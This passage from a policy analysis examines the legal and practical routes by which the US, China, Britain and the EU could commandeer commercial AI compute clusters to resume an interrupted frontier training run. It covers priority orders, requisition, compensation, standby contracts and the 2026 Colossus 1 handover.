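If the company cannot free the machines by 15 January, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. If it can, it must accept and decide which customers to suspend. It may not charge more than it would charge anyone else. The developer's engineers then log in as ordinary tenants, so the result is very close to a commercial rental.

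A priority order works well for taking over a cluster in place but poorly for moving hardware. A supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply. Cloud companies sell the use of accelerators, so an order to unplug 100,000 chips and load them onto trucks would probably fail.

A supplier may also reject an order for a service that it provides only for itself, if it has filled no outside orders for that service in the past two years. This exception could protect Meta's Prometheus site, which has no other listed user. Amazon and Oracle could not use it, because they rent out clusters to customers. The Commerce Department can overrule a rejection by directing the supplier to accept the order, but that adds a step.

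The government may want a cluster that a tenant has reserved for three years and is already using. The government would argue that the operator is still performing the tenant's contract each day, and that section 101 puts defense contracts ahead of it. The tenant could reply that the operator has already delivered the cluster, as a dealer delivers a truck, and has nothing left to reschedule. The government has the better argument if the operator still runs the machines every day and can suspend a job itself. The tenant's case is stronger if it leases the whole building and runs it with its own staff, and the government might then do better to send the order to the tenant.

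A priority order is a purchase, so limits on funding could also delay it. The Congressional Record shows that the stopgap law that extended the Act bars agencies, with some exceptions, from using its funds to start or resume a project that had no funding or other authority in fiscal year 2026. If a private company had been paying for the interrupted run, the Pentagon might need an existing budget line that covers it, or a quick exception from Congress.

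### What requisition would add

Requisition is the compulsory taking of property or its use in return for compensation. Title II of the original Act allowed it when the need was immediate and the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but kept the titles on priorities, production incentives and general provisions.

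Some writers still treat the requisition power as current. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, describe a national project that pools private computing, and state in a note that the government can use the Act to requisition resources for generating energy. Under today's Act, the government can prioritise and allocate energy supplies, so it could put a data center first in line for a power plant's output, but it could not take the plant.

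| | Priority order | Allocation directive | Requisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gets | First call on a service the company sells | A say over what the company's capacity is used for | The property or its use |
| Who runs the cluster | The company | The company | The state or its appointee |
| Can it move the chips? | Only if the company sells chips | Doubtful | Yes |
| What the owner receives | The contract price | Payment from whoever uses the capacity | Just compensation |
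| Authority in the Act | Until 11 December 2026 | Until 11 December 2026 | None since 1953 |

### Other emergency powers

The closest thing to a general seizure power is section 3816 of Title 50, which began as part of the 1948 draft law and does not require a war. The President can order articles or materials from any plant, mine or other facility able to produce them, provided Congress has authorised those articles or materials exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the owner refuses or fails to fill the order, the President can take immediate possession of the facility and have an agency run it, for fair compensation.

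The statute covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services, which is a problem because a cloud company rents out machine time. Government lawyers could argue that the data center is a plant and the trained model is the article it produces. They would also have to show that Congress had authorized the purchase of that model for the armed forces alone, and a general-purpose commercial model would not meet that requirement.

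Title 10, the code of military law, has a similar provision, long numbered section 2538, that applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. It lets the Secretary of Defense order necessary products from a manufacturer and, if the manufacturer refuses, take over a plant that can make arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the forces. An attack on a data center would probably meet the war condition, but, as with section 3816, a data center does not obviously manufacture supplies. Bush's 1991 order relied on both provisions to keep priority orders for ordinary military goods going during the Gulf War.

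Under the emergency communications powers in 47 U.S.C. 606, once the President proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment or put the facility under a government department. An owner who disputes the compensation receives 75% at once and can sue for the rest. Wire communication means carrying signals by cable between a point of origin and a point of reception, along with the equipment incidental to that. A court might accept control of the fibre that joins two training sites, but control of the accelerators would require a very broad reading of this definition, because they perform calculations and the cables between them only support that work.

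The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is narrower still. During armed hostilities, or after an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals, the President can confiscate property belonging to foreign persons, organisations or countries that he determines took part. He could therefore take a Chinese company's servers in Virginia if China had carried out the strike, but not Amazon's. The Act's ordinary sanctions power may be more useful. After declaring an emergency, the President can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, so he could stop selected foreign customers from renting American accelerators. That would free capacity without displacing any American customer, though nobody has published how much.

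Ordinary condemnation does not fill the gap either, because federal condemnation statutes mostly cover land and buildings, and servers are movable property. The government could ask Congress for a new requisition law. Congress passed the confiscation clause just described in a similar crisis, as part of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Seizure without a statute

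A president might seize a cluster anyway and cite his powers as commander in chief. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. Several justices pointed out that Congress had passed laws on seizure, including the predecessor of section 3816, and that Truman had not followed them.

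Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* has become the usual test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. A cloud company would argue that seizing its cluster belongs in the weakest category, because Congress once put a requisition power in the DPA and then let it expire. The government would reply that letting a power expire does not forbid its use, and that Truman faced a labour dispute rather than an attack on American soil. Judges may well be more hesitant to rule against a president in the week after a bombing. Even so, *Youngstown* gives a president a strong reason to use a priority order before attempting a seizure.

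### What the government would have to pay

Under a priority order, the government or its contractor pays the agreed price. If the government takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. Three cases from the 1940s and early 1950s show how courts calculate the amount when the taking is temporary.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army had taken part of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a long lease. The Supreme Court held that compensation should be based on the price a tenant would demand for moving out temporarily, which could include the cost of emptying the building, rather than on the long-term rent for an empty warehouse. For a cluster, this suggests the market rate for a short rental, with some allowance for clearing existing jobs and restoring them afterwards.

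In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company had no other plant from which to serve its customers. The Supreme Court held that rent alone was not enough compensation if the business had also lost the value of its customer routes. A small cloud company that lost its only large cluster could make the same claim. Amazon would find it harder because it has dozens of other sites.

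In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike but left the owners' managers in charge. The Supreme Court still treated this as a taking and made the government pay for the operating loss caused by a wage increase it had ordered. Leaving a data center's staff in place would therefore not exempt the government from paying compensation.

Displaced tenants have a weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable contract for steel plate when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output, and the Court awarded it nothing. A paper mill won compensation in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) because the government had in effect taken water that the mill had a right to use. A developer that leases a particular building might compare itself to the paper mill, but a customer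 with an ordinary cloud contract looks more like the steel buyer. That customer also could not recover damages from the cloud company, because the DPA protects companies that obey an order.

Using 220,000 GPUs for 100 days comes to 528 million GPU-hours, so each dollar of the hourly rate adds $528 million to the bill. Prices for large reservations are private, but two sets of public figures give a rough hourly rate for an H100.

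Berg and Ho put the H100's price-performance at 22 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar. The chip performs about 990 trillion such operations per second, so it costs about $45,000, or $1.28 an hour over four years. Berg and Ho assume that hardware is about 80% of total costs, which raises the rate to $1.60 an hour and the bill to about $850 million, before any profit for the owner.

The second set is Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion corresponded to 1.64 million H100e. If OpenAI had that much capacity for a full year, it paid about $1.13 per H100e-hour. If its average capacity was half that because it was growing fast, it paid about $2.27. At those rates, the bill would be between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion.

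These rates come from 2025 costs and from a very large customer's spending. A sudden rental at market prices in late 2026 could cost more, particularly after a strike has made accelerators scarcer. Newer chips also rent for more. If each of the 220,000 chips were two and a half times as fast as an H100, as at Colossus 2, and rent rose in proportion, the range would be $1.5 billion to $3.0 billion. Claims for lost customers would add to these totals.

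The government could find such sums, though not necessarily in the DPA fund. The law lets that fund carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money each year, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal year 2027. The government need not pay compensation before it takes over property. The Army returned the Omaha laundry in 1946, and its owner was still in court over the amount of compensation in 1949.

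### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA to make Anthropic, a frontier AI company, allow the military to use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also threatened to exclude the company from its supply chain.

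The department carried out the second threat. President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the exclusion on 27 February, and Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because an order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the national defense, while the exclusion treated it as a risk.

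The department relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon issued a preliminary injunction against one designation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, the department had conceded that it skipped a required notice to Congress about less intrusive measures. On 27 August the court set that designation aside because the statute concerned sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith.

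The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused emergency relief against the other designation, then upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The majority held that whether this second statute applies depends on what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's action. The ruling left the ban in force for Pentagon work but did not extend it to the rest of the government.

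Neither court decided how far the DPA reaches, because the Pentagon never used it. The Pentagon's threat to use it raised a harder question than taking over a cluster would. Anthropic could have answered a priority order by saying that it does not sell Claude without those restrictions, and that the regulation lets a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The Pentagon could have replied that Claude was already on the market and that the restrictions were only terms of use. That reply would be much weaker if the military wanted a model that Anthropic would have to retrain. A cloud company ordered to rent out accelerators could not make Anthropic's argument, because it already rents them out. Dodge argues that the Act gives the government priority access to GPUs, which supports an order to a cloud company but does not settle whether the government can use the Act to change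 how a developer's model behaves.

### How fast orders and courts work

The government can act much faster than a court can finish reviewing what it did.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Supplier's answer to an emergency priority order | from 6 hours |
| Supplier's answer to an ordinary DX order | up to 10 working days |
| General Motors ventilators, 2020: from the President's memorandum to a contract | 12 days |
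| Steel mills, 1952: from seizure to the first injunction | about 3 weeks |
| Steel mills, 1952: from seizure to the Supreme Court's ruling | 55 days |
| Anthropic, California: from formal determination to final ruling | 177 days |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit: from formal determination to ruling | 206 days |

The ventilator case is the best guide to how long the paperwork takes when a company is willing. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators when President Trump invoked the Act, and officials still needed 12 days to agree on quantities, dates and a price. A cloud rental is simpler, because the product already exists and has standard terms. Officials might complete the order in a day or two if they had a draft ready. Otherwise, they would first have to settle which agency is the buyer, which program the order belongs to and which budget pays for it.

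A 100-day training run would have finished before either final ruling in the Anthropic cases, but the Supreme Court's steel ruling would have come about halfway through it. An owner's best chance of stopping a takeover is therefore an emergency injunction in the first days or weeks. Anthropic won one in California but failed to get one in Washington, and in the steel case an appeals court suspended the first injunction almost immediately. If a judge halted the order in the third week, the developer would lose the cluster partway through its run and have to resume elsewhere.

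Under the DPA, officials would have to ask a judge for an order if a company refused to give the developer access. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours when the need is urgent. The company could still contest the order's legality, the delivery date or the technical details, and each dispute might delay access by several days.

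## Powers in China and Europe, and reserves arranged in advance

China has the requisition power that the United States let expire in 1953. During a mobilization, Chinese governments can take over and keep a data center with its accelerators. British ministers could give themselves a similar power by emergency regulation, though only for 30 days at a time. The European Union's crisis laws do not cover rented computing. A state could avoid much of the legal trouble by paying cloud companies in advance to hand over a cluster on demand, as the US military has long done with airliners.

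### China's mobilization law

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 governs how China puts civilian resources to military use. The legislature's standing committee revised it on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) reproduces the official text. The standing committee can order full or partial mobilization when there is a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests", a ground the 2010 law lacked. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures themselves and report to the committee at the same time.

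They could therefore act on the same day as a strike. However, Article 63 allows requisition once "the state" has decided to mobilize, so a cautious official might also want the standing committee's formal decision.

Under Article 63, as 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026) describes it, governments from county level upwards may take civilian resources if stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. The April draft of the revision, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that people or organisations own or use for production, services or daily life. A data center fits this definition much better than it fits the American seizure statutes, which were written for factories. The draft procedure has four steps:

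1. A unit of the armed forces, the armed police or the militia asks for the resource.
2. The local government organises the requisition, registers the property and gives the holder a certificate.
3. If the property needs alterations, the government arranges them with the military.
4. After use, the government restores the property to its original function and returns it. It pays fair and reasonable compensation for anything lost or beyond repair, and for direct economic losses.

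The draft does not provide for a private developer to make the request in the first step, so a company that lost its cluster would need the military to ask on its behalf.

The final law added expropriation to requisition. 聯合新聞網's *中國新版《國防動員法》將生效 台灣應該擔心嗎？* (2026) explains that the government need not return what it expropriates but must compensate direct losses. Requisition could be enough for a state that only wanted to finish a 100-day run, but expropriation would be more useful if the state wanted to strip several sites and permanently combine their hardware into one cluster.

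An owner can do little to resist. If a company refuses or delays, the government sets a deadline, then forces it to comply and may fine it. The draft mentions no need for a court order at that point, whereas American officials would have to ask a judge. It exempts household necessities and the essential goods and living quarters of welfare institutions such as nurseries and care homes. It does not exempt hospitals and banks that rent computing from the same cluster, so the officials in charge would decide whether to protect them. The law also gives no formula for direct losses, so it is unclear whether a cloud company could recover its profit on cancelled contracts.

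A second power, in Article 49, resembles an American priority order. During a mobilization, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve that work first. Hoffman points out in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that data and software are additions to the older list. Article 49 does not name computing time, but its list is open-ended, and a cloud company could hardly deny that it supplies equipment and technology. For the article to apply, the interrupted model would also have to count as a military product.

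Neither the draft nor the published articles on planning and supply mention computing power by name. 佟 (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, quotes Li Weihai, a law professor in Beijing, who lists the scheduling of computing power among the things the state can mobilize under the revised law. His reading rests on Article 8, a single sentence about developing mobilization forces in "emerging fields". The lack of an explicit mention hardly matters for a requisition, because accelerators are plainly equipment, but it matters more if the state wants a company to keep running the cluster as a service.

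The state needs the technicians for that. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists telecommunications and network security among the sectors that must provide "defense service" under Article 60. Cloud computing is not listed separately, and the draft law defines the service as support for military operations, relief of war damage and help with public order. Officials might describe a restarted training run as military support or relief of war damage, but that would stretch the definition.

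The Chinese law is furthest ahead of the American one on preparation. Article 26 makes the survey of mobilization resources part of the government's regular statistics, with continuous updates, and requires companies to answer truthfully. Officials could use the survey to collect the details of chips, networks and tenants that they would need for a takeover. Articles 27 to 29 let the state list types of construction project that must meet military requirements from the design stage. If it listed large data centers, it could require them to have networks and storage suitable for training. These articles do not show that officials have done either of these things.

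The system may work less smoothly in practice than its written rules suggest. The legal scholar Liu Ruiqiang wrote in 2022 that the old law was so general that its provisions risked becoming "zombie clauses", according to 聯合新聞網. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology who estimated that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, mostly because civilian firms are hard to mobilize. China dominates world drone production but has far fewer accelerators to spare, and its officials have no experience of mobilizing them.

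### China's national computing network

If Chinese officials could already direct work to any large computing center in the country, they would need to use requisition less often. The East Data, West Computing program, which began in 2022, is a step in that direction. It steers new data centers toward eight national hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and power. Horinger and Zhangbei, the Huawei and Alibaba sites that might have to replace each other, are both in these hubs.

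The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, leads the programme. The commission also has a new department that coordinates national mobilization, according to 최 in *中 국방동원법 전면 개정, 데이터·공급망까지 '전쟁 대비'*. The officials who plan where computing centers go therefore work in the same ministry as those who would plan their takeover.

The programme can schedule fairly little today. The National Supercomputing Internet, which opened in April 2024, lets users find and buy computing time at participating centers, and provincial and city platforms do much the same. They match each job to a center with free capacity, where the whole job normally runs. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance schedule their own private clusters. A government platform can identify 5,000 idle chips at a public center, but it cannot stop a private company's jobs to free 50,000.

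The rest is planned. In May 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set targets of 2026 for common standards and identifiers, and 2028 for connecting the country's public computing centers under them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many centers were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity and that officials wanted a national network to sell the surplus. It also cited the mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips as an obstacle. The surplus would be useful for rollouts, but less useful for pre-training if it were spread across hundreds of small centers.

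### Britain and the European Union

Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers very broad powers for a short time in an emergency, which includes war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if they are urgent and necessary to deal with some effect of the emergency, and existing law is inadequate or too slow. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisition property "with or without compensation", so ministers could write them to cover computing services as well as machines.

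The regulations normally take the form of an order by the monarch in council, but a senior minister can make them alone if the wait would cause serious delay. A takeover could therefore begin within hours. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. Ministers can make new ones, and a 100-day run would need four sets. The regulations must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down under the Human Rights Act, which protects property. That protection would give an unpaid owner a good argument for compensation despite the wording of the 2004 Act.

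Ministers would have the most trouble showing necessity. They could argue that a delay to a military model was a direct effect of the attack, but if the lost model was a chatbot, a judge might ask why replacing it was urgent enough to suspend other people's work. No minister has tested these arguments. Governments avoided Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate coronavirus law within days.

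Britain has used a different power to take civilian equipment quickly. On 4 April 1982, two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the government ordered the requisition of merchant ships under the royal prerogative, the executive's surviving common-law powers. The liner *Canberra* sailed with troops on 9 April, after shipyards had fitted helicopter decks, and the owner's crew stayed aboard. This is one of the better precedents for speed, but each ship was useful by itself, whereas accelerators would have to work together to replace a training cluster.

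The European Union has two newer crisis laws with priority powers, but neither was made for this problem. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets member states' governments, acting through the Council, declare an emergency and list "crisis-relevant" goods and services. The European Commission can then ask a company to prioritize certain orders. These requests cover only goods, and the company may decline them. The Act leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act. A finished server might fall outside that exclusion, but an order for servers would only speed up new purchases, not free a cluster already in use.

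The Chips Act of 2023 allows stronger orders. In a declared semiconductor crisis, the Commission can require certain chip factories, mainly those with special status under the Act or public support, to fill priority orders for critical sectors. It cannot direct the owner of chips already in use. Europe's factories also do not make the leading accelerators, so a priority order would not produce the chips a training cluster needs.

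European governments would have to use national law instead. France has one of the clearest powers. Since 2023 its defence code has let the prime minister requisition people, goods and services by decree when national defence urgently requires it. Because the power covers services, France could order a cloud company to run a cluster for the state, which neither EU act allows.

### Capacity under someone else's control

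Many smaller countries rent much of their computing from data centers abroad, where they cannot enforce a requisition order. Taking over a domestic company's rental contract would help only while the foreign owner kept the service running, as is true of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

Foreign-owned sites at home are easier to reach but still difficult to use. Portugal could send officials to the Microsoft site at Sines, but a cloud company manages accounts, software and much of the maintenance from elsewhere. If Microsoft withdrew its support, the government might hold accelerators that nobody on site could operate at full scale. The US government might also want the machines, and Microsoft would then receive conflicting orders from the two governments.

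China's revised law raises the same issue from the host country's side. Scholars quoted by 聯合新聞網 read the law as having no exemption for foreign firms in China. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that the law has clear conditions and procedures and that law-abiding Taiwanese firms need not worry. That reply does not contradict the scholars' reading.

Publicly funded machines avoid these conflicts, but they are small. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448. Together they would replace less than 3% of a site of 1.1 million H100e. A small state would have a smaller cluster to replace, and JUPITER might be enough for a model trained on 20,000 accelerators.

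An agreement with an ally could offer more. Two states could agree that if either lost its cluster in an attack, the other would provide part of one, on terms that the cloud company had accepted in advance. But the state that lost its cluster would have to send its checkpoint abroad and trust the host with a model important enough that an enemy had bombed the cluster training it.

### Lending computers during the pandemic

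The closest precedent for redirecting existing computers in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, whose members volunteered free computer time to researchers studying the virus. The White House science office, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and IBM put it together within a week, and the White House announced it on 22 March 2020. The first members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA, several national laboratories and a handful of universities. The consortium later grew to 43 members.

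Researchers submitted short proposals, a panel checked their scientific merit, and a second group matched each one to a suitable machine. The first projects had computing time by about early April, some two weeks after the announcement. This was very fast for organisations that usually allocate time months ahead, and nobody had to be compelled.

The amount of AI computing was tiny by the standards of 2026. At launch, the members' machines had about 34,000 GPUs. If all of them had been Nvidia V100s, the best chip in wide use at the time, they would have been equivalent to roughly 2,100 H100e, or 0.2% of the site to be replaced. Less than that was available, because the owners lent only part of the machines' time.

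The projects were also easy to place. They simulated how drug molecules bind to the virus or modelled its spread, and each ran separately on whatever machine suited it. Nobody had to clear an entire cluster or make several machines work on one problem. The two weeks are therefore good evidence of how quickly willing organisations can agree and open accounts, but only weak evidence of how quickly a country could restart a frontier training run.

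The US government tried to make the arrangement permanent. In October 2021 a White House science committee published *National Strategic Computing Reserve: A Blueprint*, which proposed a standing coalition of computer owners and experts in government, industry and universities. They would supply computing, software, data and skilled staff in a national emergency. A small program office would recruit members, negotiate agreements with them, and run exercises. The agreements would cover reimbursement and some reward for members in years without an emergency.

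The reserve was to be activated under procedures set in advance, and the program office would then rank requests and assign them to members. The blueprint left much of these procedures for the office to write. It was designed for emergencies like the pandemic, hurricanes or other disease outbreaks, in which many research teams each need a moderate amount of computing. The government does not appear to have built the reserve at the scale the blueprint proposed, and no activation is publicly known. A reserve meant to replace a training cluster would need members with far more computing capacity and much firmer promises from them.

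### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

American airlines have made such promises since the early 1950s. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, an airline commits specific aircraft to the Pentagon by contract. Long-range aircraft must be able to fly over oceans, and the airline must keep at least four crews for each one. In return, the airline gains access to the Pentagon's peacetime business of flying troops and cargo, and airlines that commit more get more of that business. The military pays for the reserve largely through flights it would have bought anyway.

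Activation has three stages, from a regional crisis to full national mobilization, and each stage calls up more aircraft. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the approval of the Secretary of Defense. Once the command assigns a mission, an airline has 24 to 48 hours to get the aircraft ready. The airline continues to operate and maintain the aircraft, while the military decides where they fly.

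Through 2025 the Pentagon had activated the fleet for three operations. The first was the Gulf War of 1990–91, when commercial airlines carried about two-thirds of the passengers and a quarter of the air cargo. The second was the Iraq war in 2003. The third, in August 2021, was a limited activation that took 18 aircraft from six airlines, only a few from each, to move people who had left Afghanistan. The airliners flew between bases outside the country while military aircraft served Kabul.

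### A standby contract for accelerators

A contract on this model would be an ordinary commercial agreement, and the government could enforce it without arguing over whether computing counts as a material, a facility or a plant. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators it would have to specify at least

- the exact cluster, by building, chip model, scale-up network, scale-out network and storage speed, and not just its H100e,
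- who may activate it and on what grounds, with a first stage for rollouts alone and a second for the whole cluster,
- the handover times, for example a tenth of the machines in 24 hours for testing and the rest within 72,
- which tenants leave first, which ones stay, and a matching clause in every tenant's own contract,
- the developer's software, already installed or stored nearby, and a full set of current access permissions,
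- the technicians who stay, how many shifts they cover and what security clearance they need,
- protection for the model's parameters while they are on another company's machines,
- the retainer, the hourly rate after activation, and payment for displaced customers,
- the length of the takeover, the terms for extending it and the condition in which the cluster goes back,
- who pays if the enemy bombs the replacement as well, and
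- regular exercises, with a minimum training speed that the cluster must reach.

A government would be more tempted to cut the exercises than any other term. Without them, nobody would know whether the checkpoint loads, the network holds up or the old permissions still work. They cost little compared with the cluster. At the rate of $1.60 per H100e-hour derived earlier from Berg and Ho's figures, two full days a year on 100,000 H100e would cost about $7.7 million, plus the cost of interrupting the tenants.

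The retainer is harder to set. Keeping 100,000 H100e idle all year would cost $1.4 billion at the same rate, and keeping 1.1 million idle would cost $15.4 billion. A standby contract lets the owner sell the capacity until the emergency, so the government only has to cover the discount tenants want for accepting a small risk of eviction. If that discount were 5%, the retainer would be about $70 million a year for 100,000 H100e and $770 million for 1.1 million. The 5% is illustrative, and tenants with urgent deadlines might demand much more, particularly when relations with the rival state were getting worse.

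Peacetime government business would probably be a weaker reward for cloud companies than it is for airlines. The Pentagon's main cloud contract of 2022 has a ceiling of $9 billion, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle over several years. That is small compared with what those companies earn from commercial customers, so the government might have to pay the retainer in cash.

Accelerators from different providers are harder to combine than aircraft from different airlines. If an airline sends 17 aircraft when the plan called for 18, the military loses about 6% of the seats, and an aircraft from United can carry the passengers booked on one from Delta. But 18 groups of accelerators in 18 clouds do not form a single cluster for pre-training, and a cluster with the wrong chips may contribute nothing until engineers have rewritten the software. The training run also has to move to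 wherever the cluster is, while aircraft can fly to where they are needed.

Clusters also go out of date much faster than aircraft. An airline can commit the same plane for twenty years, but within two years a cloud company may have added a new generation of chips and changed the network, and the frontier training run may have outgrown the site. A government would have to revise the contract at least as often as the developer changes its training setup.

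The airline model works quite well for rollouts, because a government could sign up dozens of clouds and accept some failures. It would have to name one or two specific large clusters for pre-training, and the frontier developers already using them would want a high price for letting the government interrupt their training runs.

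## Taking over a running cluster where it stands

Once the state has a right to a cluster, whether by order, contract or consent, engineers must stop the running jobs, move or drop the customers, clear their data, transfer control, install new software, test the machines, load the interrupted training run's checkpoint and resume training. Nobody has published a timed account of the whole sequence. The closest thing is a commercial handover in Memphis in 2026.

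### The Colossus 1 handover

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm. Anthropic expected to gain more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), published the same day, gives the same number of GPUs. Both companies said the capacity would serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, so the announced purpose was inference.

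Neither statement gives a start date. Anthropic doubled some usage limits on the day of the announcement, but it also credited its other recent computing deals, so this doesn't show that Colossus 1 was already handling requests. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) assumes a 1 June start, based on the words "within the month".

The payments are better evidence of how much capacity SpaceX had handed over. According to a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, the fee was $1.25 billion a month, with capacity "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". Two months at the full fee would have been $2.5 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed between April and June had brought in $1.6 billion by the end of June. If most of this came from Anthropic, SpaceX had handed over a large part of the capacity by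 then.

The revenue isn't enough to determine when the last GPU at Colossus 1 changed hands, because Google also bought capacity from SpaceX around this time and may account for some of the $1.6 billion. Anthropic's contract also covered part of the newer Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs, according to the revised prospectus quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*.

By the third quarter, Anthropic was almost certainly a very large tenant. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* puts that quarterly revenue at $14.58 billion. The customer therefore paid about $1.7 billion a month, more than the original full fee.

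A large share of the site seems to have changed hands within eight weeks of the announcement, and perhaps all of it within four. Some preparation probably began before the announcement, since Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he had spent much of the previous week with Anthropic's senior staff.

A wartime takeover would be harder because SpaceX wanted this deal and had largely stopped using the site before Anthropic took it over. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes an analyst who thought the site had capacity that users of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, "never grew into", and cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential. According to Musk's posts in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

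Because Anthropic was using the cluster for inference, it could also serve users from the first working rack while engineers prepared the rest, whereas a large pre-training run has to wait until most of its cluster is ready. Colossus 1's mixture of chips made it awkward for training anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

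### Choosing whom to displace

A takeover moves the loss from one user to another without restoring the capacity that the enemy destroyed, so the state has to decide who bears the loss. It could fall on a rival laboratory's research, on paying customers, or on the users of the developer that lost its cluster.

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of what each would cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 among three uses. The last column of this table converts the money to chips at $1.60 per H100e-hour, the rate derived earlier from Berg and Ho's figures.

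| Use | Cost | Share | Rough average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% | 850,000 H100e |
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% | 340,000 H100e |
| Free users | at most $0.64 billion | 7% | 90,000 H100e |

The total of about 1.29 million H100e is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million for December 2025. Anthropic's fleet was growing, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. The split differs between companies and changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's split was even in 2025, but research took a larger share the year before.

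Research is the least disruptive use to interrupt in the short run, because no customer loses a service and no revenue stops at once. The rival's training clusters also already have the right kind of network. But if the state takes most of a rival laboratory's training capacity for 100 days, the laboratory's next model could be delayed by about as long.

Displacing paying customers costs much more. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the same half-year, or almost $7 for each dollar it spent on computing for those customers. Renting 100,000 H100e for 100 days costs about $384 million at the rate above. If the chips had been serving typical paying customers, the lost revenue would be about $2.6 billion. An operator would try to lose less than this by dropping the least valuable work first.

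That lost revenue is only part of the damage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, many of them to write software or handle office work. Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, about $127 million a day. Nobody has estimated what a day without the service would cost its customers, but they presumably value it at more than they pay.

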